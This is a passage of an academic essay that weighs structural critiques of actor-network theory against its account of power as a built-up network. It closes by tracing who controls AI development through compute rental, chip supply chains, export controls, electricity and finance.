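Even so, the article maintains that a flat description, which puts all actants on one level, is a bad way to study centres of power, mainly because an ANT user follows the actors' own explanations and gives up any standard for judging whether these are true or whether the outcome is desirable. Callon, for example, advised sociologists to study how economists' models help to create markets in which people do calculate, rather than denounce economists for reducing people to calculators. Latour, however, criticises sociologists for imposing their own categories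 on the people they study. The article reasonably asks why sociologists are criticised when economists are patiently observed. Sociologists' ideas have had effects too, so an even-handed analyst would have to be as curious about "class" as about "the market".

### The charge of conservatism

In *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?*, Whittle and Spicer (2008) go further and call ANT politically conservative. Their criticism concerns organisation studies, where researchers had used ANT to study topics such as factory technology and management fashions, and they say they are not judging the theory as a whole.

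Whittle and Spicer argue that a study of translation favours the victors and pushes excluded people further to the margins. It also ignores that some people have far more opportunity than others to translate anybody. An analyst who asks only whether a network held together has no reason to treat bribery or intimidation differently from persuasion. By describing all this neutrally, they say, the analyst reinforces it.

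Their best point is that the studies they criticise apply a double standard to interests. The manager who builds a network shrewdly pursues his own interests, while the employees he recruits have only the interests he constructs for them. This conflicts with Callon's remark that nobody could have known what Renault wanted, because an analyst who can't know a carmaker's interests can't know a manager's either.

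Several of the founding ANT studies were about failures, as Whittle and Spicer themselves note, so the complaint about victors needs correcting. Callon's three researchers, for example, lost their scallops. The founding studies share the builders' point of view, whether or not the builders succeed. "Conservative" also seems too strong a word for a description, since a good account of how managers got a new machine accepted could be as useful to the union as to the next manager.

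Whittle and Spicer's objection also conflicts with Elder-Vass's, so the two can't simply be added together as a case against ANT. Whittle and Spicer complain that ANT users attribute real, inherent properties to things, as Callon did when he explained the failure of the French electric car partly by a catalyst that didn't work. They would rather ask how people came to interpret the catalyst that way. Elder-Vass, by contrast, thinks that ANT users don't take real properties seriously enough.

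### Adding structure to the history of a lamp

Klein and Kleinman make a more practical proposal, that analysts begin with questions about structure. They mainly criticize Pinch and Bijker's approach, but add in a note that a modified version of their criticism would apply to ANT. Bijker tells researchers to find the relevant groups by asking a few participants to name others, then asking those people in turn. Klein and Kleinman reply that the participants may not know who is missing or why.

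Klein and Kleinman's best example is Bijker's fluorescent lamp. The high-intensity version that lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on protected sales of both bulbs and power, whereas the proposed high-efficiency lamp would have let consumers buy less electricity. Bijker mentions in passing that "the public was not informed". Klein and Kleinman suspect that this explains more of the outcome than the ideas the two industries shared. A few large firms can organise much more easily than many households that each have little at stake, and the firms tightly controlled who took part in the design. The lamp manufacturers were also constrained, because they knew they couldn't promote any new lighting without the electricity companies' help.

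A group may also have formed because of events that preceded the technology. Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency that built dams and generated power, and showed how local farming groups influenced it. These groups had grown out of earlier government programmes of agricultural advice. An analyst who started with the Authority would find them already formed, and might suppose that a shared view of the project had brought them together.

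Klein and Kleinman use cases like these to draw up a list of questions. They ask who may attend the meetings where a design takes shape, whether one party depends on another for supplies or customers, and who has money, access to politicians, or a claim that most people already regard as common sense. The answers lead to testable predictions. A government that is the only possible buyer of a weapon should have more say in its design than a government whose supplier can sell elsewhere. Employers should be able to decide the design of new factory machinery where workers are poorly organised.

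An analyst who starts with such a list may find what she expects, which was Callon's worry about sociologists who assume classes and interests in advance. But she can check how many suppliers an industry has, and the number may be evidence against her view. The list is therefore more useful than general claims that structure matters.

### Domination in the design of machines

Klein and Kleinman look for structure mainly in the relations among the people who make, buy and regulate a technology, while Feenberg also looks for it in the technology itself. His position, which he calls *critical constructivism*, keeps the constructivists' case studies and their conclusion that no technology has to take the form it does. But he thinks that capitalism affects who gets to choose that form, and that an analyst can't reduce capitalism to a list of associations.

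His central concept is *operational autonomy*, the freedom of managers to choose technical means without answering to the people who live with the results. A company's owners mostly want it to meet financial targets, so they leave the choice of machinery to managers. Managers favour machines that need less skill, because these make labour cheaper and the pace of work easier to control. Knowledge that craftsmen once had goes into the machinery, and workers who have lost it are in a weaker position when managers next choose machinery. At every step the manager can give a good reason based on efficiency, and nobody has to wish the workers harm.

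The Soviet Union looks like a problem for this argument because its factories had no capitalist owners but much the same managerial control. Many social scientists concluded from this that modern technology requires bosses. Feenberg answers that the Soviets adopted Western machines and management methods, and that the pattern of control came with them. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting control from above, so it is hard to tell how much the machines contributed.

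A machine designed for an unskilled and obedient operator has what Akrich and Latour call a script, and Feenberg acknowledges that his theory resembles theirs. He disagrees with them about emphasis. He says that most modern technology and management are meant to suppress the agency of both people and things. An analyst who starts by assuming that everything has agency may not notice how much work has gone into suppressing it.

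Feenberg thinks such designs can change. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist helping them tested it and found lead. Environmental protesters have changed industry on a much larger scale, and engineers now follow some of their demands as standard procedure, though the protests are long forgotten. Each new requirement slightly reduces the managers' freedom. But as Feenberg admits, the public almost always makes its demands after the technology is in use.

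### Marxist and feminist versions

Other critics have made related arguments against *new materialism*, a group of theories that, like ANT, treat matter as active. Paul Rekret argued in *The Head, the Hand, and Matter* (2018) that the separation of mind from matter, which some philosophers regard as an intellectual error, is a feature of capitalist society, so better philosophy alone would not end it. In *Turning the Turn* (2017), Susanne Lettow used feminist and Marxist theory to argue that new materialism's general claims about matter distract from relations of power.

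Feminists have also criticised ANT directly. In *Beyond the Network* (2025), Mladenović cited Donna Haraway for the complaint that attention to networks often obscures gendered power. He added that other feminist scholars, including Susan Leigh Star and Annemarie Mol, had worked within ANT and changed it by bringing in questions of care and the body.

Mads Ejsing's *The arrival of the Anthropocene in social theory* defends new materialism against Marxist critics and argues that it is compatible with criticising capitalism. Ejsing is probably right about this compatibility, but a Marxist might still doubt that new materialism would help anyone make the criticism.

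### Denying structure, missing it and not looking for it

Critics of ANT often conflate the claims that ANT denies structure, that it cannot detect structure, and that its users seldom look for it. These claims need different evidence, and they are not equally true. Mladenović, for instance, criticises ANT for refusing to engage with structural forces, for lacking theoretical tools, and for producing studies that stay with small-scale negotiation, as if these were one fault.

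Latour denies that there is a further level above the connections between actors that has a power of its own, but he does not deny inequality. He wrote that "there is no society, no social realm, and no social ties", and Elder-Vass concludes that ANT could recognise the causal role of structure only by abandoning its basic commitments. But *What has become of critique* points out that Latour also wrote that to drop the ordinary vocabulary of sociology altogether "would be silly as well as pedantic". *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that some places have far safer connections, to many more places, than others do. He could say that the owner of the packing plant has safer connections to banks and lawyers than the job-seeker has to anybody, and this would be a good part of the truth about them.

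The claim that ANT cannot detect structure is stronger than the evidence for it. No single decision to hire a man shows that women earn less, because the employer can usually give a reason for the choice. The pattern appears when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and Latour's rule allows an analyst to use payrolls and surveys as traces. Mladenović reports Callon and Law's argument that researchers can study inequality by tracing how it emerges and how people and things maintain it. But an analyst who follows the actors in one project has no particular reason to look at payrolls. Mladenović also cites David Bloor's complaint that ANT is better at describing how somebody exercises power than at explaining why the same groups keep having it. That complaint seems right, and more tracing within a single case would not solve the problem.

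Critics have a stronger case when they say that ANT's users seldom look for structure, but this objection is about researchers' habits and does the least damage to the theory. Whittle and Spicer found organisation researchers applying Callon's four moments in one setting after another, from academic publishing to corporate environmental policy. They give examples from one field and don't measure how common the habit is. There are exceptions, such as Timothy Mitchell's work on colonialism and fossil fuels and Eyal Weizman's on the architecture of the Israeli occupation, which *What has become of critique* mentions. Both draw partly on Latour and are plainly about domination.

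Mladenović and Prodanović want such work to become normal. They describe capitalism as an exceptionally strong network of economic, legal and technological ties, and say ANT can help identify these ties but offers no way to break them. They want to keep the theory and extend it with political economy, feminism and decolonial thought, so that researchers also ask how power becomes concentrated and who benefits when a network survives. In a footnote, they suggest using ANT to map highly uncertain situations and theories of structure to explain how the results affect the established order.

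The packing plant case is harder to divide this way, because the job-seeker's five uncertain weeks happen while it is already settled who owns what. A researcher who put off studying ownership would not understand why she took the job at the petrol station.

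## The defence: power is a result to be explained

Actor-network theorists accept that the owner of the packing plant is in a stronger position than the woman who needs a job there. They object when an analyst uses the owner's power to explain what happened and stops there. They want to know what that power consists of, who put it together and what maintains it.

### How a small actor becomes a large one

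Callon and Latour made this case in their 1981 essay by drawing on Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagined roughly equal people who lived in fear of one another and escaped that fear by agreeing that one man or one assembly would speak and act for them all. The sovereign becomes enormously powerful without getting stronger or cleverer, and he differs from his subjects only because they have authorised him. The book's title page shows him as a giant whose body is made up of hundreds of small people.

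Callon and Latour liked this picture because it treats size as something an actor acquires, but they thought Hobbes was too narrow in making a contract the only way to acquire it. Actors also grow by persuading, threatening, calculating and building machines. When one of these efforts succeeds, the actor can put the resulting relation in a black box and stop attending to it. On this account, a large actor is a small one sitting on many black boxes. A government can plan a railway, for example, because its ministers don't have to keep arguing about what the currency is worth or whether the police will come to work.

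Baboons also have alliances and rivalries, as Latour learned in Kenya from the primatologist Shirley Strum. But a male who wants to keep an ally has to work at it in person every day, because he has little to use except his body and his wits. People can also use walls, uniforms and written contracts, which keep working when nobody is there.

According to *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, Callon and Latour complained that sociologists, like politicians, change their framework when they turn from a small actor to a large one. In their view, a sociologist who treats the state or the ruling class as a single unit from the start helps close black boxes he ought to open. They joke about this in the subtitle of their essay, which is about how actors "macrostructure reality" and how sociologists help them.

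One of their examples is the quarrel between EDF and Renault over the electric car. EDF's plan reduced Renault to making bodywork, and for a while EDF looked like much the larger actor. Within a few years, Renault's engineers had attacked EDF's forecasts and technology and reopened these black boxes. The episode shows that an actor's size can change, but it does little to answer the critics. EDF and Renault were both big state-owned companies before and after the quarrel, and a garage owner with his own ideas about transport would not have been able to draw EDF into one.

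### Commands that other people carry out

Latour (1986), in *The power of associations*, starts from the paradox that nothing happens when an actor merely has power, yet when he exerts it, other people perform the action. His example is Amin Gemayel, who officially had power over all of Lebanon as its president during the civil war, but whose orders few people obeyed. Latour concludes that nobody can own power, and that the word is a convenient name for what happens when many other people do as somebody wished.

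He contrasts two accounts of how a command spreads. In the diffusion model, a command gets its force from the person who issues it and keeps spreading until something slows it down. The analyst has to explain only the delays and failures, and can attribute these to resistance or poor communication. In the translation model, a command has no force of its own. It spreads only if people pick it up, and each of them adapts it to their own project, so the analyst has to explain why it spread at all.

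Suppose a health minister orders hospitals to record every infection. One hospital manager complies because the order gives her a reason to ask for new computers. A ward sister fills in the forms because she hopes they will settle an argument with the laundry. The figures reach the ministry, and the minister looks powerful. But he knew nothing about the argument with the laundry, and an analyst who credited the result to his authority would miss most of what happened.

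If society consists of chains like this, it can't also be the force that drives them. *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes* (Tollis, 2012) quotes Latour: "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together."

The translation model makes the people in the chain sound freer than they may be. Another nurse on the ward might fill in the forms only because she would lose her job if she refused. Latour can reply that a dismissal is one more command, which needs a manager to sign a letter and a payroll clerk to act on it, and either could refuse. This is correct, and it explains how regimes sometimes collapse in a week. But the nurse obeys partly because she expects the manager and the clerk to obey, and they expect the same of each other, so none of them can safely be the first to refuse. The model has room for these expectations, but "a project of her own" is an odd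 way to describe obeying to avoid dismissal.

### Keys, cameras and prison walls

If people have to take up a command anew each time, domination ought to be fragile, but often it isn't. Latour (1991), in *Technology is Society Made Durable*, explains this by the objects people build into their relations. His simplest case is a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk. He asks them and then puts up a sign, but many forget or can't read the language. So he has a heavy metal weight attached to each key. Guests who never cared what he wanted now hand in their keys because the weights drag down their pockets.

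The manager wanted the guests to return their keys, but they do it to get rid of a nuisance, so they aren't exactly obeying him. Latour calls what the manager wants a *program* and what the guests do instead an *anti-program*. He shows that each addition gets a few more guests to return their keys, until only the very stubborn and some absent-minded ones still don't. The additions take money and ingenuity, and the manager has had to make an ally of whoever manufactures the weights.

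The weight doesn't do this alone. Latour imagines a manager who attaches the weights but stops asking for the keys and puts up no more signs. His guests carry both key and weight around the city. In *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network* (1992), Law similarly points out that prison walls resist escape only while there are also guards. Durable materials make a relation last longer, but somebody has to maintain the arrangement, and Latour denies that domination is "a capital that can be stored in a bank".

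His larger case is the Kodak camera, which he takes from the historian Reese Jenkins and breaks into 36 stages. George Eastman began with photographic plates, in a trade that other firms could easily enter. He then created roll film, but professional photographers found it inferior. In the late 1880s he turned to people who had never taken a photograph and offered them a 25-dollar camera that held a hundred exposures. His company did all the developing. A decade later, it had sold hundreds of thousands of cameras.

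By then, Latour says, customers were in a sense forced to buy a Kodak, because everything around them pointed to the Eastman company's shop. But this domination is visible only at the end of the story. The project could have failed at many earlier stages. The mass market that Eastman came to dominate did not exist until his camera helped to create it, so an analyst can't explain the camera's success by Eastman's control of that market.

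Latour's list also includes an investor's capital, an expensive patent that Eastman bought from an inventor called Houston, and finally the purchase of all the remaining patents. The critics would focus on these items. Eastman could shut out competitors by buying patents because the law already let a company own an invention it had not made, and because he had the money. Latour includes the patents as links in the chain, but he didn't set out to explain why such links were available only to a man with capital.

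### Rooms where people add things up

Critics often say that ANT gets stuck in local detail and never reaches the large structures. Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, answers that there is no separate level of large structures to reach. He describes social scientists as permanently dissatisfied. They study an office or a street and find that much of what matters there came from elsewhere, so they turn to "society" or "culture". They then find these too abstract and go back to the street.

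Latour proposes to follow the connections from one local site to another. A national unemployment rate, for example, exists because clerks collect forms and statisticians in an office add them up. That office is no bigger than others, but it is better connected. What looks large-scale is a summary people produce in what he calls a "very local, very practical, very tiny locus".

Latour calls such places *oligopticons*, a play on Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which one guard could watch every cell. People in an oligopticon see very little, but they see it well. The staff of a traffic control room can follow the cars on certain streets, as long as the cable is intact. In *Reassembling the Social*, he similarly argues that trading floors and army command posts are powerful because of the lines running in and out of them.

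This is good practical advice. A researcher who wants to know how a bank controls its branches can find the room it controls them from, see what appears on the screens, ask what the staff would miss if a line went down, and find out who isn't allowed in. If she starts with "finance capital" instead, she may never learn any of this.

This argument works less well where nobody calculates the total. The job-seeker's town has a going rate for unskilled work, but no office sets it. Each employer looks at what the others are advertising and offers about the same. Latour would say that the rate is then made in several small rooms instead of one, which is true. But the low rate is a fact about all the employers together, and it limited what she could earn whether or not a statistician had ever calculated it. Latour even says that economies emerge out of economics. Economists do shape markets by measuring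 them, but she had rent due in five weeks regardless of what they measured.

### No different in kind

Law wrote his *Notes* in the early 1990s, shortly after the Soviet Union had fallen apart, and he begins with the collapse of social orders. When an order collapses, people discover that their masters had hidden weaknesses, and Law asks why they hadn't noticed before. He recommends analysing the powerful in the same way as anyone else. He writes that "Napoleons are no different in kind to small-time hustlers", and he thinks the same of IBM and a seafood stall. Where one actor is larger than another, the analyst should find out how it got that way.

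Treating power as a result has an openly political purpose. If power belongs to the ruler himself, or to a system far above everyone, his subjects can do little about it. If it depends on clerks, guards, roads and ledgers, any of these may fail, and the clerks and guards may change sides. Law concludes that researchers should study the methods of the powerful and note that things "could and often should be otherwise". Latour similarly argues that opponents of an invisible and all-embracing force will lose, whereas they can test a set of small ties one at a time.

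This is also why both men think that explaining outcomes by power flatters the powerful. If a chief executive's order succeeds because four hundred people found some use for it, he would still like to believe that it succeeded because he gave it, and a sociologist who explains the outcome by his power agrees with him. In *A Sociology of Monsters*, the collection that contains Latour's chapter on keys and cameras, Law (1991) objects on moral grounds that anyone who thinks of the powerful as a different sort of being colludes in making them more powerful.

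In the same introduction, though, Law concedes to his critics that much of the best research in his field is more or less blind to class, race and gender, and he thinks the method is partly responsible. If Thomas Edison took no interest in gender while building his electricity system, a historian who follows Edison will probably miss it too. Researchers also tend to choose heroes to follow, even when they mean to deflate their reputations.

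Law illustrates the question of size with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money. Actor-network theorists had usually sided with Hemingway. Law decides that both may be right, because a large enough difference in quantity can become a difference in kind. His example, from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, is the choice between an IBM computer and one made by the smaller British firm Acorn. The machines may be equally good, but once most people have bought an IBM, the next buyer needs a computer that works with everybody else's, and the Acorn's merits hardly matter.

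A year later, in the *Notes*, Law again said that the mighty are no different in kind. The two statements are compatible if he means only that analysts should begin without assuming a difference. He says as much at the end, where he grants that the powerful and the wretched really do differ in practice, and that the differences lie in the methods and materials each can use. This position is easier to defend than the line about Napoleon, and it is fairly close to that of Klein and Kleinman, who also want to know what resources each side has.

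The political promise is harder to assess. Opponents of an order can know that it consists of many links without knowing which one to break. Often they already know that things could be different and lack only the savings to hold out. Modell's complaint that ANT overrates people's freedom to change things applies here, although Law calls ordering a struggle and does not suggest that the wretched usually win it.

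### Latour on critics, climate and elites

By the early 2000s, Latour had a new reason to distrust explanations that appeal to hidden power. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour 2004) quotes Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist who admitted that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his side and advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of certainty. Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty goes into making a fact. He asked whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies, and why he found it so hard to say that global warming was simply true.

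He then criticised other critics, comparing a popularised version of Pierre Bourdieu's sociology with conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both, he said, people start by disbelieving whatever others say about their motives, then explain events by powerful, hidden agents. Academics prefer grander agents, such as society or capitalism, but he found the structure of the explanation troublingly similar.

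The comparison is unfair, and Latour's own evidence counts against it. Somebody who suspected in 2002 that organised interests were keeping doubts about climate science alive would have been correct, and Luntz's written advice proves it. The conspiracy theories about 2001 are wrong because the evidence refutes them, not because they explain events by the aims of powerful people. Latour's rule about traces would have separated the two cases.

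Latour says in the essay that he is not trying to reverse course, though readers often take it as a confession. *Latour's Metamorphosis*, an obituary essay in New Left Review after he died in 2022, calls it an accusation, because when he wrote that "we" had gone wrong, he mostly meant other people. That seems right about the sections on Bourdieu, but the pages on climate science read more like real worry.

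His politics changed later. In *Down to Earth*, a pamphlet from the late 2010s, he suggested that climate change was a kind of class war waged by the ruling class. He hypothesised that some of the elite had concluded that the planet could not support prosperity for everyone, and had stopped pretending to share a future with the rest. In his last book, published in 2022, he and Nikolaj Schultz called for a new "ecological class" to take over the role that socialists had given to industrial workers.

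Latour's late books discuss elites and classes, which his critics had accused him of ignoring. New Left Review argues that these books show the limits of his tools, because he never accepted that social relations might be powerful even where description could not immediately reveal them. On this reading, he ended up restating familiar left-wing positions in his own vocabulary while still criticising Marxists.

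Latour did concede something about subject matter, since he could hardly accuse a ruling class of waging war and still treat class as a sociologist's invention. He conceded much less on method. His ecological class does not yet exist. Somebody has to assemble it from people who depend on the same soils, rivers and species, which is how he had always said groups form. The ruling class in *Down to Earth* is harder to reconcile with his method, because he credits it with a shared understanding and a shared plan, the sort of claim for which he used to demand traces. He had some, including ExxonMobil's spending to promote doubt about climate change after its own scientists had studied the danger. These are good evidence about an oil company, but they don't show that a whole class had reached a decision, so they fall short of his earlier standard.

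### When the links are replaced

The critics' hardest question is how an advantage lasts once it has been built. An ANT study can show how Eastman or a hotel manager built one. But people retire and machines wear out, and the advantage often remains after every part of the original network has gone. The packing plant would keep its advantage even with a new owner, new machinery and new staff.

Law's example of a lecture is a good test. He stands on a stage, facing rows of students with pens and paper. An overhead projector amplifies what he says and gives them little chance to answer back. The students could storm the podium, but as long as they don't, the projector helps define who is the lecturer.

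Next term a colleague takes over the course, and the year after that all the students are new. A few years later a digital screen replaces the projector. ANT can explain why the lecturer's advantage survives these changes. The parts don't all change at once, so each newcomer walks into a room where the desks already face the front. The hotel works the same way, since it keeps the same heavy keys while the guests change every night.

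Suppose the university sells the building and moves the course online. Nothing from Law's lecture theatre remains, yet the lecturer still talks and the students still take notes, because she sets the examination and employers ask for the degree. An ANT researcher could discover this without any theory of structure, since students often ask whether something will be in the exam. But the researcher's explanation now rests on the lecturer's position between the students and the jobs they want, rather than on the desks and the projector. That position stays the same whoever holds it and whatever equipment they use.

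Law has a partial answer. Some patterns, he says, are widespread and deep-rooted, and so many people perform them that they become routines that anyone building something new can more or less take for granted. The designers of an online course, for example, copy the lecture rather than invent a new way of teaching. Law compares this to institutional isomorphism, the theory that organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. In his study of managers, he identified four such patterns, or strategies, which he called enterprise, administration, vocation and vision. He suggests that strategies like these may reproduce themselves in many places without anyone planning them.

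Elder-Vass said that ANT has no theory of why some arrangements last. This idea begins to supply one, but Law introduces it with "arguably" and adds a note comparing it to Foucault. The idea also describes a largely implicit pattern that reproduces itself across many sites, which many sociologists would call a structure.

Copying explains why an arrangement persists, but not why the same people keep benefiting from it, and an arrangement can persist after they stop benefiting. Law remarked in 1991 that IBM's advantage was reversible in principle, because Acorn could build a machine that ran IBM's programs. Other manufacturers were already selling such machines. The standard flourished, and IBM eventually sold its personal computer business. Making the computer that worked with everyone else's was still an advantage, but IBM no longer had it. A theory of positions explains well why that advantage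 continued, but tracing better explains how IBM lost it.

Some of Latour's earliest work covers the opposite case, in which the same people keep losing. New Left Review recounts that he was in Abidjan in the 1970s, in the French civilian service, when a development agency asked him why so few Ivorians held managerial jobs. He reported that racist attitudes were an obvious barrier, but he also described what he called the "creation of incompetence". Ivorians were placed in posts where they had little chance to become familiar with the key technologies. This would make them look unqualified for promotion and reinforce any existing belief that they were incapable.

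That explanation would still hold if almost everybody in it were replaced. A new manager without any prejudice would look for Ivorians with the right experience and find hardly any, because his predecessors had kept them away from the machines. Every step also leaves traces in job assignments and training records, so the explanation is consistent with Latour's rules. But Latour came to the problem because the agency had asked him to explain who was missing, not by following the engineers and managers who were building up the factories.

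## Who controls AI: what tracing connections shows and misses

Control over AI is concentrated if a few firms, states or people decide how to build and use the most capable systems. Most people who worry about this think of the companies that make the models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude). An ANT researcher would pick one thing these companies do and find out whom they depend on to do it, without assuming from the start that they are in charge.

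A training run, the long computation in which a company turns enormous amounts of text and other data into a working model, is a good example. Suppose OpenAI starts one.

### Following a training run upstream

OpenAI probably doesn't own the chips it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch, a research group, uses company disclosures and financial filings to estimate the computing capacity ("compute") each company uses, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic, though the ranges are wide enough that DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

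Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch also thinks that most AI compute probably isn't used for the most capable models. Owning the chips is a different kind of control from deciding what those models will be like.

The chips have three main ingredients. A logic die does the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed it data, and advanced packaging joins them. Epoch's analysis of the chip supply chain suggests that memory and packaging were in tighter supply than logic in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the memory and of CoWoS, the packaging made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. A researcher who looked only at market shares would expect logic fabrication to be the tightest point, because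 TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity for it.

The difference matters because phone and computer makers buy much of the remaining logic, and Epoch points out that AI chip designers could outbid them for more. For memory and packaging, the designers mostly bid against one another. Epoch estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of their component spending in two years. Nvidia anticipated the shortages and reserved fabrication, packaging and memory before its rivals did, according to an analysis by research firm TrendForce in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

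TSMC in turn needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments are also involved. The Trump administration suspects that an ASML machine reached China, which ASML says is impossible (TechSpot, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, 2026). Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to tighten their controls on China and would cover the sale and servicing of some older ASML machines. The Dutch trade minister opposes the bill's reach and will ask Washington not to enforce it if it passes, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Bloomberg and Reuters. ASML's finance chief says the bill would speed up China's work on competing machines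 (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). ASML has a financial interest in saying this, since it expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China.

The run also needs electricity and money. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough by Epoch's comparison to power about 1.5 million American homes. A utility has to agree to supply that much power. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and investors and lenders have to believe they will get their money back.

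All of these are obligatory passage points in Callon's sense, though much more solid than the one his three researchers set up on paper.

The trace is most useful for working out who could stop the run, and how soon. The cloud provider or the utility could switch off the chips tonight. If TSMC's packaging lines closed, tonight's run would continue because the chips are already in the building, but next year's larger run might not happen. A ban on selling lithography machines would take even longer to have an effect, though a ban on servicing them could work sooner, since the machines eventually stop without maintenance. So an official who wanted to halt a dangerous training run would go to the data centre, while one who wanted to influence who can train models in 2032 would go to the Netherlands, where the machines are made. Attributing the run to "Big Tech" would not help an official choose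 between the two.

### Replacing whoever holds a position

Structural critics would ask why so many names on the same list belong to companies that were already rich. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, took up this question in *Artificial Power* (2025). At the start of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked like challengers to the established technology companies. Two years later, the institute counted Microsoft, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI among the main players, along with OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, and Anthropic, which Amazon and Google backed.

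The institute's explanation starts in about 2012, when researchers found that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The companies that already had both hired the researchers and helped to make "bigger is better" the field's working assumption. Cloud providers now earn money by renting computing power to the challengers, and the institute argues that they benefit from the boom in data centres even if the boom in AI disappoints. Its claim that no profitable uses were "even on the horizon" now looks weak, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly since. But this does little to weaken the argument about ownership, because the two companies use some of that revenue to pay the cloud providers.

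In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Neff (2025) describes how one kind of advantage turns into another. Amazon used its early lead in online selling to build computing infrastructure, then rented it to other companies, and now supplies much of the computing behind AI. Each step is easy to trace, but tracing one training run doesn't show that only a few companies were in a position to take the last step.

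A fairly simple way to tell which explanation fits a given case is to replace whoever holds a position, leave everything else alone, and see whether the advantage remains. If the newcomer gets it too, the position explains it. If the old holder takes the advantage with them, it came from what that company had put together, which tracing should find. Nobody can run this experiment on the chip industry, but companies do sometimes replace one another.

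Google has partly replaced Nvidia's chips with its own. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed. Google therefore kept its advantage as an owner of compute even as it changed supplier. The other large cloud companies still rely mainly on Nvidia. SpaceX, a newer owner, built data centres for its own AI models and has begun renting some of the capacity to outsiders, including Google and Anthropic, which has gained a new supplier but still rents compute from others.

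TSMC's advantage, by contrast, depends for now on its own equipment and experience. Intel has a rival packaging technology, which TrendForce reports it hopes to produce in volume for customers in 2027, but nobody has fully shown how well it performs at scale. A chip designer therefore can't yet move its orders to Intel and expect the same result. If Intel succeeds, TSMC may lose some of its advantage, much as IBM did when other manufacturers learned to build compatible computers.

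The test's weakness is that only a company with billions to spend could have become Anthropic's new landlord, so a swap between two such companies can't show what would happen if somebody poorer tried. A structural critic would say this is her point. An actor-network theorist would answer that the "position" SpaceX took over consists of further links that the swap left untouched, such as property law and banks' willingness to lend. That description seems right to me, but the theorist will find those links only if she studies what stayed the same while the companies changed.

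### Governments that act before anyone asks

Structural critics also argue that business has some protection from government even without lobbying, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom did in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a government makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, some people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Officials know this, so they drop many proposals before anyone objects. The investors don't need to coordinate, and most of them will never hear of the proposals.

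Neff's account of Britain fits this pattern. The Labour government that took office in 2024 inherited a weak economy, said that growth must come first, and tied its hopes for growth to AI. Neff writes that anyone who calls for regulating the technology sector is immediately branded anti-growth. Under those conditions, a civil servant with an idea for stricter rules might reasonably decide not to write it down.

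An ANT researcher could interview the civil servant, but she would first have to guess that he existed. Lindblom's critics could point out that technology companies also lobby openly, and that ministers may sincerely believe the forecasts. Silence in Whitehall could therefore result from fear of losing investment, from lobbying or from sincere belief. The best evidence would be a comparison like Crenson's, between governments with similar beliefs about AI but different needs for investment.

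### Decoys

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) try to combine tracing with an account of lasting power. They describe what they call the Project of AI, in which financiers and companies arrange money, infrastructure and political relationships to their own benefit. The technology is only one part of this project.

They take from ANT the idea that heavy things, in this case data centres, make an arrangement durable. They take from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire, the idea that the most powerful people are those who can set a network's goals and connect it to other networks. They also draw on economic sociology, which holds that dominant firms compete with one another but together keep the market stable, partly by getting governments to adopt rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

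Their main contribution is the idea of a *decoy*, something that draws critics' attention to the details of the technology while its backers keep building their network. Companies create some decoys on purpose, and well-meaning critics create others.

One decoy is the question of how to define AI. In 2023, entrepreneurs, academics and charities rewrote their funding proposals to be about AI, which was easier because the term is vague. Scholars who argue over the definition do nothing to redirect the money, and they help keep attention on AI.

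The belief that AI is inevitable works in a similar way. The predicted date for human-level AI can move forwards or backwards without much weakening the prediction, and a local setback becomes a reason to invest more. Vertesi and colleagues see this belief even in workshops that ask communities how they would like AI systems to work, because the organisers assume the systems are coming.

The disruption decoy is the debate about how many jobs AI will eliminate. While people argue about the number, companies use AI to justify ordinary restructuring and move work to other countries. Vertesi and colleagues note that the industry was much less keen on disruption in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that threatened American companies' expensive approach. Many of those companies tried to shut it out.

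Regulation can be a decoy because companies may ask for it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI developers. Rules that established companies help to write tend to suit them. Vertesi and colleagues prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts powerful "gatekeeper" companies, to its AI Act, which regulates the technology and often leaves firms to assess their own risks. (The fifth decoy is safety.)

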